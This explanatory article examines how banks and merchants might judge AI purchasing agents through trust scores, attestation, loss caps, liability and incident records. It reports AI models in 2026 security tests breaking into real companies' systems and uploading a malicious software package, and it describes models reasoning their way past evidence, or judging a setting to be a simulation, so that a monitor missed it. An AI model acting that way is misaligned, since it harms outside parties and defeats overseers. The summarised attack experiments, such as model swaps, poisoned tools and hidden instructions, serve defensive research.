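GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, has published a specification that separates keeping records on agents from scoring them. It builds on the Agent Name Service, which Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. A registration authority checks that an operator controls a web domain. It then issues certificates for the agent and records each registration, renewal and revocation in a transparency log. Separate firms, called Trust Index providers, read these logs, add information from sources such as insurers, auditors and payment networks, and evaluate the agents.

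The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026) requires five separate scores from 0 to 100:

- integrity: whether the agent's software and setup are sound
- identity: who is behind it
- solvency: whether it can pay for damages
- behaviour: how it treats others
- safety: whether it might leak data or cause harm

A strong score in one area can't make up for a weak one in another. In the specification's main example, a payment agent considers wiring $50,000 to an invoicing agent that scores 95 for identity and 12 for solvency, and refuses. Averaging the scores would hide such a weakness. In another example, a travel agent averages 69 but scores 15 for solvency, so it should only look things up, while a trading bot that averages 62 qualifies for small purchases.

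The provider signs every evaluation, so the bank can keep it as evidence and an auditor can check it without contacting the provider. The evaluation includes the time, the five scores, a recommended trust level and codes for specific concerns, such as an outdated proof of funds. The provider returns a stored evaluation in about 50 milliseconds. If the bank wants a fresh proof that the agent has money, the provider sends the agent a new challenge, which takes five to ten seconds.

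Providers choose their own formulas, so two of them can score the same agent differently. But the specification requires them to give older observations less weight and to let complaints fade more slowly than praise.

For the bank, the main weakness is the evidence about how agents behave. The shared logs record who registered an agent and when, but not whether it overspent. Behaviour scores can draw on disputes, endorsements and user ratings, but the specification doesn't define who observes an agent's conduct or how those reports reach the provider, so the wholesaler would have no specified way to submit its complaint.

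Records of serious misconduct do have a defined format. A registration authority or a governance body can sign an entry that links the agent's operator to a specified kind of misconduct, and providers should share these entries. The wholesaler can't create such an entry itself, so it would have to persuade one of those bodies to do so. That step could filter out false accusations, but a body that handles fraud may have little time for a single order over the limit.

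The specification also tries to avoid the mistakes of early anti-spam lists, whose operators could block whole ranges of internet addresses without hearing from the people affected. A misconduct entry should therefore cite evidence and have an expiry date, and the agent's operator may be able to appeal to someone other than the body that issued the entry. Providers must treat the entry as one input to a score and never use it to block an agent automatically.

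### What a score must carry under AGTP-TRUST

A score is of little use if the bank can't tell who computed it or when. The draft modeled on consumer credit, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026), concentrates on this problem. It requires a score from 0 to 1, the time at which the issuer computed it, and a signature covering both, so that nobody can attach today's date to last month's score.

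Before using a score, the bank must check its signature, range and age, and whether the bank recognises the issuer. If any check fails, the bank must not base its decision on the score. A revision from 30 October 2026 adds that a score without a time counts as no score, although the rest of the agent's identity document remains valid. A bank applying these rules would have to disregard the reply in Sharif's August draft, because the listed fields include neither a time nor a signature.

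Hood recommends different maximum ages for different actions. A score can be up to 24 hours old when an agent only looks something up, but no more than 30 seconds old for a purchase. Yet the draft allows issuers to wait up to five minutes before they recompute the scores of agents that make purchases. If an issuer waited the full five minutes each time, a bank that asked at a random moment would find a score less than 30 seconds old only one time in ten. The other nine times, it would have to wait, accept an older score or request a new one, and the draft doesn't yet provide for such requests.

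The draft also comes closer to counting violations than Sharif's does. One of its suggested dimensions, behavioural history, includes how often an agent exceeded its budget or acted outside its permitted scope. An issuer may publish this as a separate number, so the bank could see that an agent with a good overall score has a poor history, though the bank still wouldn't see the order or the contract. Hood lists the method for computing this dimension as unfinished work.

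Hood advises against plain averages because strong results in one area can hide a failure in another. Under Sharif's formula, for example, an agent with 100 on four dimensions and 0 for anomaly history has a raw score of 80, enough for level 4. The bonus might lower that score after recent anomalies, but 60 clean transactions can add 30 points.

### What companies already sell

Credit bureaus and payment networks have begun to offer parts of such a service. Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust on 30 April. It establishes identity by linking a verified consumer and their device to the AI agent acting for them, and issues a token that a merchant can check at the time of purchase. According to Experian's product page, *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, the service also establishes the agent's authority to act by checking which purchase, amount and merchant the consumer approved.

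Experian's Agent Registry also keeps a score for each agent based on its behaviour over time, so that a merchant can approve agents it considers safe and challenge or block others. Of the products described here, this is the closest to what the bank wants. But Experian doesn't explain on its product page which behaviour counts or how much a broken spending limit would affect the score. It also designed the service around consumers who send agents shopping, while the procurement agent works for a company.

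In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* that the security firm DataDome was joining the service. DataDome claims to assess each agent's session on a merchant's site in under two milliseconds. This could detect strange behavior during the session, but it may not identify an agent that broke a contract last week and is behaving normally today.

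According to Experian's announcement, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm that an agent is legitimate and that a consumer authorised it to act. Experian presents its own scores as an addition to the protocol, which suggests that the protocol doesn't supply a history of the agent's conduct.

Visa and Mastercard have been working with Ant International on a shared protocol that could save merchants from supporting a different system for each network. The protocol would help the bank with the procurement agent only if it also carried reports of what agents had done elsewhere.

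### Dependence on one firm

The most serious objection to a trust authority is the power it gives one company. If every bank uses the same score, that company can cut an agent's limit from $50,000 to $1,000 everywhere by lowering the agent's score from 80 to 79. Sharif also requires an emergency switch that can halt all payments by one agent, by one developer or by every agent in the system. *ATTP* recommends that two independent operators approve any system-wide freeze. The August draft has no such safeguard, and it concedes that anyone who breaks into the authority can forge scores.

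Supporters of the Trust Index reply that no single provider needs to hold this power. Courtney and colleagues let any organisation run a registration authority, a log or a Trust Index, and several providers can use the same logs to evaluate agents. If one provider treats the procurement agent unfairly, the bank can consult another. Hood similarly proposes that the bank combine scores from several independent issuers. Issuers could also publish their scores in a transparency log, which would make it harder to give one bank a score of 0.9 and another 0.4 for the same agent.

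Competition works well for information that everyone can read, such as registrations. Evidence of conduct is harder to share because payment networks hold the data on disputes and reversed payments, which a new provider may not be able to get. Hood invites established credit bureaus to score agents because they already have systems for collecting data and handling disputes. Those advantages could speed up adoption but could also leave the market to a few large firms. In March 2026, the Trust Index specification still treated growth beyond one registration authority and one provider as a future step.

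*ATTP* also lets operators run their own trust authority. If the supplier ran the service that scores its own agent, it would no longer depend on AgentPass, but the bank would again have to ask the supplier whether the agent can be trusted.

### Fees and hidden formulas

An authority has to pay for its staff and computers, and a fee for each query would take the largest share of small transactions. One cent is negligible on a $40,000 payment, but it is about 3% of a 30-cent purchase, the average on the marketplace mentioned earlier. Sharif's public query needs no login, which makes it difficult to charge for. The recommended limit of 120 queries a minute from one internet address is enough for a stationery shop, but a large bank would have to combine its queries or arrange special access, which the authority could charge for.

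Because evaluations are signed, the operator could instead buy one and attach it to every payment request while it remained fresh, so the bank would pay nothing. But the authority would then earn its income from the firms it scores, and a strict authority might lose customers to a lenient one. Bond-rating agencies face the same conflict of interest. The bank could protect itself by accepting evaluations only from authorities it has chosen.

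The objection to hidden formulas is that a bank can't judge a score without knowing how the authority produced it. Hood accepts that formulas may be the provider's intellectual property, but recommends that providers publish a description of their method and the weight of each dimension. Sharif publishes the weights but hides each agent's results. Under either compromise, the supplier's competitors and customers can't work out exactly why an agent scored 65.

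A bank can still test a score without knowing the formula. Lenders do this with credit scores by checking whether people with low scores default more often. The bank could keep every score it receives and compare it with later disputes and losses. If agents above 80 caused as many losses as agents at 65, the score would be useless for the bank's purposes. The test requires many payments, so a small merchant would have to rely on someone else's results.

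## The case for checking the agent now instead of its history

A trust score and a list of complaints both describe the past, but an operator can change an agent's software in a second. If the supplier replaced the procurement agent's model this morning, the bank could learn little about the new model from a thousand clean transactions under the old one. The wholesaler's complaint could also mislead the bank if the supplier has since corrected the instruction that caused the overspend. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) warns that a provider can change the model behind an unchanged listing without any current protocol detecting it.

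Long records also favour agents that arrived early. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that buyers may concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories, even when this is inefficient. A new agent has no history, so the bank needs some other reason to accept its first payment.

The bank could instead verify what the agent is running, limit how much it can lose, and hold the operator liable for the rest. The wholesaler's experience makes this attractive. The wholesaler knew the agent's limit was $20,000, so its own software could have rejected the $35,000 order without any information about the agent's past.

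### How Agent Trust Infrastructure checks an agent

Nguyen and Husain's system, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), combines checks on an agent's identity and software with rules about what the agent may do. Suppose the supplier and the bank both use it.

Each organisation runs its own certificate authority for its agents. Before the first request, the supplier and the bank exchange their authorities' public keys, so they need no common authority above them. The procurement agent's certificate lists its identifier, organisation, role, issuer and validity period. The bank checks that the supplier's authority signed the certificate, that the identifier matches the key used for the payment request, and that the certificate is still valid. Each authority can certify only its own organisation's agents, so a thief who breaks into the supplier's authority can't issue certificates in the wholesaler's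 name.

In configuration attestation, the supplier's authority writes three approved values into the agent's identity token: the model, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt. With each request, the computer hosting the agent sends a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the bank compares it with the token. If someone has replaced the model, the values differ and the bank refuses the request, even though the agent's key and certificate are still valid.

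But the supplier chooses the approved values, and it may choose badly. A match shows only that the agent is running what the supplier approved. If the approved prompt told the agent to ignore spending limits, the agent would still pass, and the bank couldn't spot the instruction because it sees only the prompt's hash.

ATI then checks every tool call, meaning each time an agent reads or writes data. Ordinary code applies the rules, so a persuasive message can't change the result. The test version has three rules:

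- An agent from one organisation can't change another organisation's records.
- Nobody can process the same transaction twice.
- A sensitive office can't release more than one record at a time.

The second rule would stop the bank from paying the same invoice twice. The bank could also add a rule of its own, such as a maximum payment for agents it has never dealt with.

Finally, each organisation keeps a signed log of the actions it allowed, with the agent, model, time and tool for each. The log is also a history of conduct, but each organisation keeps it for its own audits. Nguyen and Husain don't propose a service that would let a stranger search it.

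### What the ATI experiments found

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that did the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They used two of the organisations to run 14 kinds of attack. They tried five variations of each attack on each of five models, repeating each three times, for 75 trials per attack. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were already old when the study was done. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had failed. Four of the judges were also being tested, so some judged their own transcripts.

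The table gives the share of trials in which the attack failed, for eight of the 14 attacks:

| Attack | No defence | All checks | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent's model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Alter its system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Replace a tool with a poisoned copy | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Use a stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Certificate check |
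| Resubmit a processed transaction | 15% | 75% | Tool-call rule |
| Order another organisation to change its records | 15% | 71% | Tool-call rule |
| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% | Nothing |
| Combine private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | Nothing |

Across all 14 attacks, containment rose from 43% to 84%. Without any defence, an attack failed only when the model refused or happened not to carry it out. Nguyen and Husain ran three of the attacks under only two conditions, with no defences and with the check meant to stop the attack, and inferred the other values included in the totals. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about equally often with and without ATI (92% and 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

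The substituted model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the agent's job, so its behaviour gave no sign of the swap. Attestation caught the swap every time, but comparing the running model with the approved one will almost certainly reveal a difference if the information is truthful. Getting truthful information from another firm's computer is harder, and the experiment didn't test this. The simulation ran everything in one process and compared values directly, with no signed report from a remote machine. It also checked the agent that received a request, while the bank needs to check the agent that sent one. Nguyen and Husain have released software that checks the sender, but their results come from the simulation. Even with that software, whoever controls the supplier's computer could send a false report.

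Secure hardware, which ERC-8004's validators could also use, would make such reports harder to fake. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes processors that run sensitive programs in a protected area and produce a proof that a remote verifier can check without inspecting the machine. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) objects that an agent with such a proof can still acquire new tools unnoticed. The proof is also usually unavailable for models rented through a cloud service, as the supplier's probably is. The paper suggests rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, but the bank would then need access to the supplier's inputs.

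Collusion remains unsolved. In the test, one request collected private data about a student from two offices to build a combined profile. Legitimate requests can look identical, so a rule against this one would block them too. ATI therefore allows the request and flags it in the log for a person to review.

### How AgentValve limits losses

A party that can't tell whether an agent is honest can still limit how much it could lose. AgentValve limits losses for agents that buy from strangers. It protects whoever pays, so the example here involves a buyer and an unknown seller.

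AgentValve uses a network like TrustChain's, but the capacities are amounts of money. Each payment needs a route from the buyer to the seller and ties up capacity along it until the buyer gives feedback. *AgentValve* illustrates the idea with a small network, shown here in dollars:

```
buyer A --$10--> dishonest seller --$1,000 each--> 4 fake sellers
buyer C --$10--> dishonest seller
```

Buyer A pays $10 to one of the fake sellers. The payment ties up the $10 link from A to the dishonest seller, so the protocol blocks A's next payment to any of the five identities. Buyer C can also pay $10, and then the group can receive nothing more. The two buyers can lose at most $20, no matter how many fakes the seller creates or how well they rate one another. All the fakes share one limit, whereas in TrustChain each of a thousand fakes received its own small score.

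The general guarantee is:

F(t) ≤ C(t)

F(t) is the most that honest agents can lose at time t, counting both payments still awaiting feedback and further payments the protocol would allow. C(t) is the total capacity of all links from honest agents to dishonest ones. The inequality holds because every route from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must cross at least one of these links. A program on the blockchain moves the money and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two payments can't use the same dollar of capacity.

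The guarantee covers a single moment, and the limit can grow over time. If the buyer gives positive feedback, the protocol frees the reserved capacity and adds the price of the purchase to the direct link between buyer and seller. Neutral feedback only frees the capacity, and negative feedback removes it permanently. A buyer who starts with a $10 link and always spends the maximum can spend $10, then $20, then $40. After 12 satisfactory purchases totaling $40,950, the seller can take $40,960 through that link in a single fraud. So AgentValve also relies on history, which it stores as a spending limit instead of a score.

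Slow detection weakens the protection further. If the buyer misses the deadline for feedback, the protocol treats the feedback as neutral and frees the capacity. If buyers discover a seller's frauds only after the deadline, the seller can take the same $10 repeatedly.

New sellers can buy their first link from a trusted participant called a TrustRoot. A non-refundable fee of $10 buys $10 of capacity, so nobody gains by splitting the money among many fake sellers. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, as with TrustChain's seeds.

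A dishonest buyer can also do damage by leaving negative feedback, which destroys capacity on links between other agents. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of a route. If routes can have at most six links, each dollar that dishonest buyers have paid to honest sellers can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents.

For the experiments, the researchers built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The links had a median capacity of about $12. When the researchers added up to 10,000 fake identities behind groups of participants they had marked as dishonest, the amount at risk stayed at each group's original limit. Two simpler schemes, which let buyers spend in proportion to a seller's positive feedback, put 10,000 times as much at risk. Few real buyers would follow ratings so mechanically,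 so the comparison exaggerates AgentValve's advantage.

The limits also blocked a lot of honest trade. Of 100 sample payments, none larger than about $12, only 50 went through even under the most generous route settings. Another 44 failed because the network didn't have enough capacity on any combination of routes. In a denser artificial network with 8,192 participants, all 100 sample payments succeeded. Fees are another obstacle for small purchases. A payment over a direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is 13% to 70% of a 30-cent purchase.

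### Holding the operator liable

The bank has little reason to investigate the agent if the supplier must pay for the agent's mistakes and can afford to. Suppose the supplier has $60,000 in its account and has signed a contract that makes it responsible for every instruction carrying the agent's signature. The bank can pay the $40,000 and debit the account, and the supplier bears the loss if the agent ordered the wrong parts. The agent's record would matter more if the account held $5,000 and the bank had to lend the rest, but even then the bank might care more about the supplier's finances.

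Fisher and McCormack (2026) come close to this view in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*. Fisher runs the blockchain company Integra Ledger and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, so both have a professional interest in recorded agreements and dispute resolution. They argue that an agent has no independent legal existence, and that a counterparty should ask whose authority it acts under and what the limits of that authority are. They want every agent's action to be traceable to a person or company that the counterparty can find and hold to an agreement under a known body of law. They think reputation can add to this but not replace it, because a good history doesn't show who the actor is.

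*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise argues that the companies behind agents must answer for them. It discusses Air Canada, which claimed its software was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024.

There is also an economic argument. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The supplier chose the procurement agent's model, wrote its prompt and can switch it off, while the bank can do none of this. Liability gives the supplier a reason to use that control. The paper adds that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before being certified.

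*Quantifying Trust* (2026) applies the same idea to single jobs. A neutral service holds the customer's fee in escrow until the work is done. For riskier jobs, the customer can pay a premium for cover, and the agent's side locks up collateral. An evaluator then examines the result. If the agent made an unauthorised transfer that the policy covers, the customer can claim compensation and the agent's side may lose its collateral. The customer needs no record of the agent's earlier jobs, though the underwriter may well want one.

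### When the operator can't or won't pay

Liability works less well without a contract. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they couldn't foresee or control. The law of agency also usually limits a principal's responsibility to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The supplier could therefore tell the wholesaler that it never authorised a $35,000 order. The bank can settle this in its account agreement, but an agent that buys from hundreds of strangers a day may have no such agreement with any of them.

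An operator may also have little to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses this "judgment-proof" problem for the most advanced AI systems. A shell company with $500 can't compensate anyone for a $15,000 loss, and it has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily because it can never lose more than its $500. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect, and the paper concludes that the law must make insurance compulsory for such firms. A bank could get a similar result by refusing agents whose operators can't prove they are insured.

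Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that human liability will be enough even when the human can pay. They expect agents to become more independent and to do some harmful things without asking or telling anyone. They propose a new kind of company that humans own but AI systems run. The company would hold its own money and computing power, and could lose them in court. They think this would give the AI systems in charge a reason to obey the law, since the systems would need those resources to pursue their goals.

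Suing over a small purchase costs more than the loss, so if a thousand buyers are each cheated out of 30 cents, none of them will go to court on their own. A public record would at least let each of them warn later buyers.

### Why supporters of records remain unconvinced

An agent can misbehave while running exactly the software its operator approved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which a company lets its procurement agent spend $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Attestation would not detect the problem, because the agent's model, tools and prompt have not changed.

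Likewise, if the agent in the running example overspent at the wholesaler last week under its approved configuration, and the supplier has changed nothing since, a successful attestation only confirms that the bank is dealing with the software that overspent.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to close this gap for agents on large shared computing systems. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within constraints derived from its authorised job. A similar check could catch an order above a known spending limit. But somebody must write the constraints first, and a bank can't observe what the agent does at the wholesaler.

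Spending caps don't help a buyer choose between sellers. If two unknown sellers each have a $10 limit, the buyer can lose only $10 to either, but would still want to know that one of them cheated 40 customers last month. For a business that makes thousands of small purchases, these losses could add up to a lot of money.

Insurers need information too. Suppose a careful operator's agent causes a $15,000 loss once in 1,000 payments, and a careless operator's agent does so once in 100. The expected loss is $15 per payment for the first and $150 for the second. If an insurer has equal numbers of both and can't tell them apart, it must charge at least $82.50 per payment to break even. Careful operators may then decline the cover, which leaves the insurer with the careless ones and forces it to raise the price. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which favours a gradual move towards insurance, therefore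 expects premiums to depend on reputation, safety certificates and past performance.

That history is hard to find. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that cyber insurers already work with sparse incident data. It tries to estimate losses from an agent's observable behaviour, where the agent operates and what its customers could lose. Insurers are still interested. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who include QBE Insurance staff, have published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for insuring agents.

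However, an insurer doesn't need a public record. It could require the supplier to hand over its logs and report every dispute as a condition of cover, as insurers do with other risks. The wholesaler's complaint would then affect the supplier's premium without the bank reading it. A public record would still help the insurer catch a supplier that left something out of its reports or logs.

### Using the approaches together

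Insurance can also make an operator less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore proposes tying liability to checks on whether the agent kept within its constraints. An insurer could, for instance, refuse to pay if the operator had switched off attestation or changed the model without telling anyone.

Attestation can also make a record more useful. If each complaint included the agent's configuration at the time, the bank could check whether the agent is still running the same one. A match would make last week's overspend more relevant, while a new model would be a reason to give less weight to both the complaint and the earlier successes.

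A record can help set the caps, as in Sharif's spending levels. Tomašev and colleagues would also require oversight of low-trust agents. Xiong and colleagues explain that ERC-8004 follows a similar principle, with client feedback meant for low-stakes tasks and independent validation for more valuable ones.

The bank could combine these methods based on how much it could lose. If the supplier's account can cover the payment, a valid certificate and the contract may be enough. If the bank has to lend part of the $40,000, it could also require attestation and proof of insurance, and read the wholesaler's complaint before deciding how much to lend.

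## Whether a recorded violation is true and a clean record complete

An open ledger, a trust authority and an insurer all depend on someone reporting what agents did. The wholesaler's complaint could be false, and if the bank finds no complaint, someone may have left one out. Signatures don't rule out either problem. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out a general standard for public logs of signed statements. It warns that statements may be deliberately or accidentally false, and that registering a statement proves only who produced it.

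Two records can contradict each other even if both have valid signatures. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. One entry, OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), states that the model altered the company's internal systems and so harmed its property. Another, OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), appears to describe the same event but states that no actual damage occurred. The OECD could sign both entries, and both signatures would be valid.

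The bank can check some violations without trusting whoever recorded them. Suppose the wholesaler attaches a contract with a $20,000 limit, signed by the supplier, and an order for $35,000, signed with the agent's key. The wholesaler can't forge either signature, so the bank only has to compare the two amounts. The wholesaler might have left out an amendment that raised the limit to $40,000, but the supplier could then produce it. A complaint that the agent misled a customer or leaked a price list is much harder to check this way.

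### How outsiders learned of the 2026 testing incidents

Unreported violations may be the bigger problem. AI developers test their models' hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. In 2026, a configuration error left several exercises built by the testing firm Irregular connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google then broke into real companies' computers. The models weren't doing business for anyone at the time, but the cases give some idea of how long a serious act by an AI system can go unrecorded.

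| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own report |
| Anthropic, a fourth | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic's follow-up |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | A news report, then Meta's confirmation |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | A news report, then Google's confirmation |

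Anthropic began reviewing its test runs only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within two days, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, a Claude model attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database of customer or other production data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

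Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access, including one from January that involved a break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. An honest trust record based on the July report would therefore have been incomplete.

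Meta's case became public through Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the confirmation, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking when it had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim and whether it had notified any federal agency. Her letter describes the victim only as an undisclosed organisation.

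Google waited the longest to disclose. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them seven weeks later, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had contacted the affected companies.

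The companies' accounts also leave some doubt about who told whom. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says it told four developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic says it found its incidents itself and then told Irregular. Both could be true if Irregular sent its notices afterwards. Signed notices with reliable time stamps would show the order of events.

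### Who could write the entry

Five kinds of author could report the procurement agent's overspend:

| Author | What it can observe | Reason to lie or stay silent | How the supplier can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the supplier) | The agent's prompts, tool calls and dealings with everyone | A bad record costs it business | It writes the entry, so it can include its explanation |
| Counterparty (the wholesaler) | Its own dealings with the agent | It may want a refund, or want to keep a customer | With the contract, the order or proof of a later agreement |
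| Independent monitor | The activity that the operator lets it watch | The operator may be paying it | By asking for the data behind an alert |
| Auditor | Logs and interviews, after the event | The operator usually pays it | By commenting on the findings before publication |
| Court or regulator | Evidence that the parties submit or that it demands | It gains little by lying but may ignore small cases | At a hearing or on appeal |

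In the testing incidents, the developers were in the best position to write an entry because they held the transcripts. Irregular could have written one too, since Anthropic says either firm could have caught the problem by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Victims could not report an intrusion they hadn't noticed, and even one that found an intruder in its server logs might not have known that the intruder was an AI model, let alone which one. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, so PyPI could have recorded an attack, but it could have attributed it only to a newly created account. The wholesaler can more easily identify the agent, because the agent signed its order.

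Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes one case reported by an outside tester. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. The Institute was running the test itself and had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had a better view of the model than most counterparties will ever have of another firm's agent.

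An operator can also misunderstand what its own agent did. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. In September, it concluded that its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong. Further experiments suggested that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An entry that listed only which systems the models entered and when would have needed less correction than one that also explained why. Birkholz and colleagues allow an author to register a new statement about the same subject, so the bank can read the correction alongside the original.

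Monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's reasoning after the event and flags signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor for the procurement agent should therefore compare each order with the contract limit instead of relying on the agent's explanation of why the order was acceptable.

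An auditor can look more deeply, but usually needs the operator's consent. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. An audit like this makes sense for a break-in, but would cost far too much for a $15,000 overspend. A court's finding would be even more convincing, but most disputes over small purchases never reach court.

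The bank should therefore give some entries more weight than others. It could hold a payment because of the wholesaler's complaint alone, but refuse to deal with the agent only if the supplier admits the violation or an arbitrator confirms it. To do this, it needs to know who wrote each entry and what evidence they had.

### What developers must report by law

Some developers have a legal duty to report serious incidents, but the reports go to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers:

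- access to or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

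The testing incidents probably fall outside this definition. They involved no known deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and requires reports to go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The bank would not learn about the procurement agent through either law. Both apply to companies that develop frontier models, and the supplier only uses one. An overspend is also far below their thresholds. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and publishes only anonymised summaries. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to do it, but a bank still can't look up the report.

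### Why an agent can't be trusted to present its own complaints

Some designs let an agent carry signed credentials and show them to whoever it deals with. This works well for favorable information, such as a certificate of insurance, which a supplier has good reason to show a bank.

A complaint is different because the supplier benefits from hiding it. Suppose the agent holds 40 signed references from satisfied merchants and one signed complaint from the wholesaler. It sends the bank only the 40 references, all with valid signatures. The bank doesn't know how many documents the agent received, so it can't tell that one is missing. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject statements that lack proof of registration in a log they trust. That would stop the agent from presenting unregistered references, but it wouldn't make the agent hand over the complaint.

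The bank can avoid this by fetching the agent's record from a keeper that the supplier doesn't control. Or it could require a recent certificate stating that the issuer knows of no confirmed violations, and treat a missing certificate as a warning. The agent would then gain nothing by withholding its documents. But the certificate only helps if its issuer has received the wholesaler's complaint.

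### The SCITT profile for agent actions

The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) is meant to make an agent's history harder to edit by having the operator write it and an outside party keep it. It adapts SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the general standard by Birkholz and colleagues, to agents. Every "material action" must produce exactly one signed record. Material actions include moving money, making a contract, opening regulated data and making a decision that affects someone's rights.

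For the $35,000 order, the record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and operator | 7f3a, the supplier |
| Agent version | The model and software in use |
| Action type | Contract execution |
| Time | 26 November, to the millisecond |
| Input and outcome | A hash of each, with optional summaries |
| Tool calls | Each tool used, with hashes of its input and output |
| Outcome state | Completed |
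| Sequence number | 42 |

The supplier signs this record and submits it to an "evidence custodian", an organisation with no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The custodian checks the record's signature, format, times and position in the agent's hash chain, then returns a signed receipt. It may never delete or reorder the record.

No field marks the order as a violation, and the draft states that the evidence does not establish whether an action was correct or legal. The supplier may choose to include its own instructions to the agent, such as a maximum price, but the wholesaler's limit isn't one of them. If the supplier omits both its instructions and the optional summary, the bank sees a completed contract and some hashes. The bank needs permission to see even those, because the draft requires custodians to restrict access. The profile is better suited to helping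 an auditor reconstruct a dispute than to warning a stranger.

Emirdag published the first version in April 2026. It expired on 15 October, and no later version appears to have replaced it. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has a commercial interest in the idea. Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) makes the record format free to use but keeps the company's record-keeping infrastructure proprietary.

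### Violations that never enter the record

Emirdag's custodian rejects a record if its sequence number doesn't follow the previous one. The draft treats a gap in the numbers as evidence that someone has suppressed a record. This works only if the supplier hides the record after numbering it:

```
                        order A    overspend    order B
Honest supplier            41          42          43
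Hidden after numbering     41          --          43    gap
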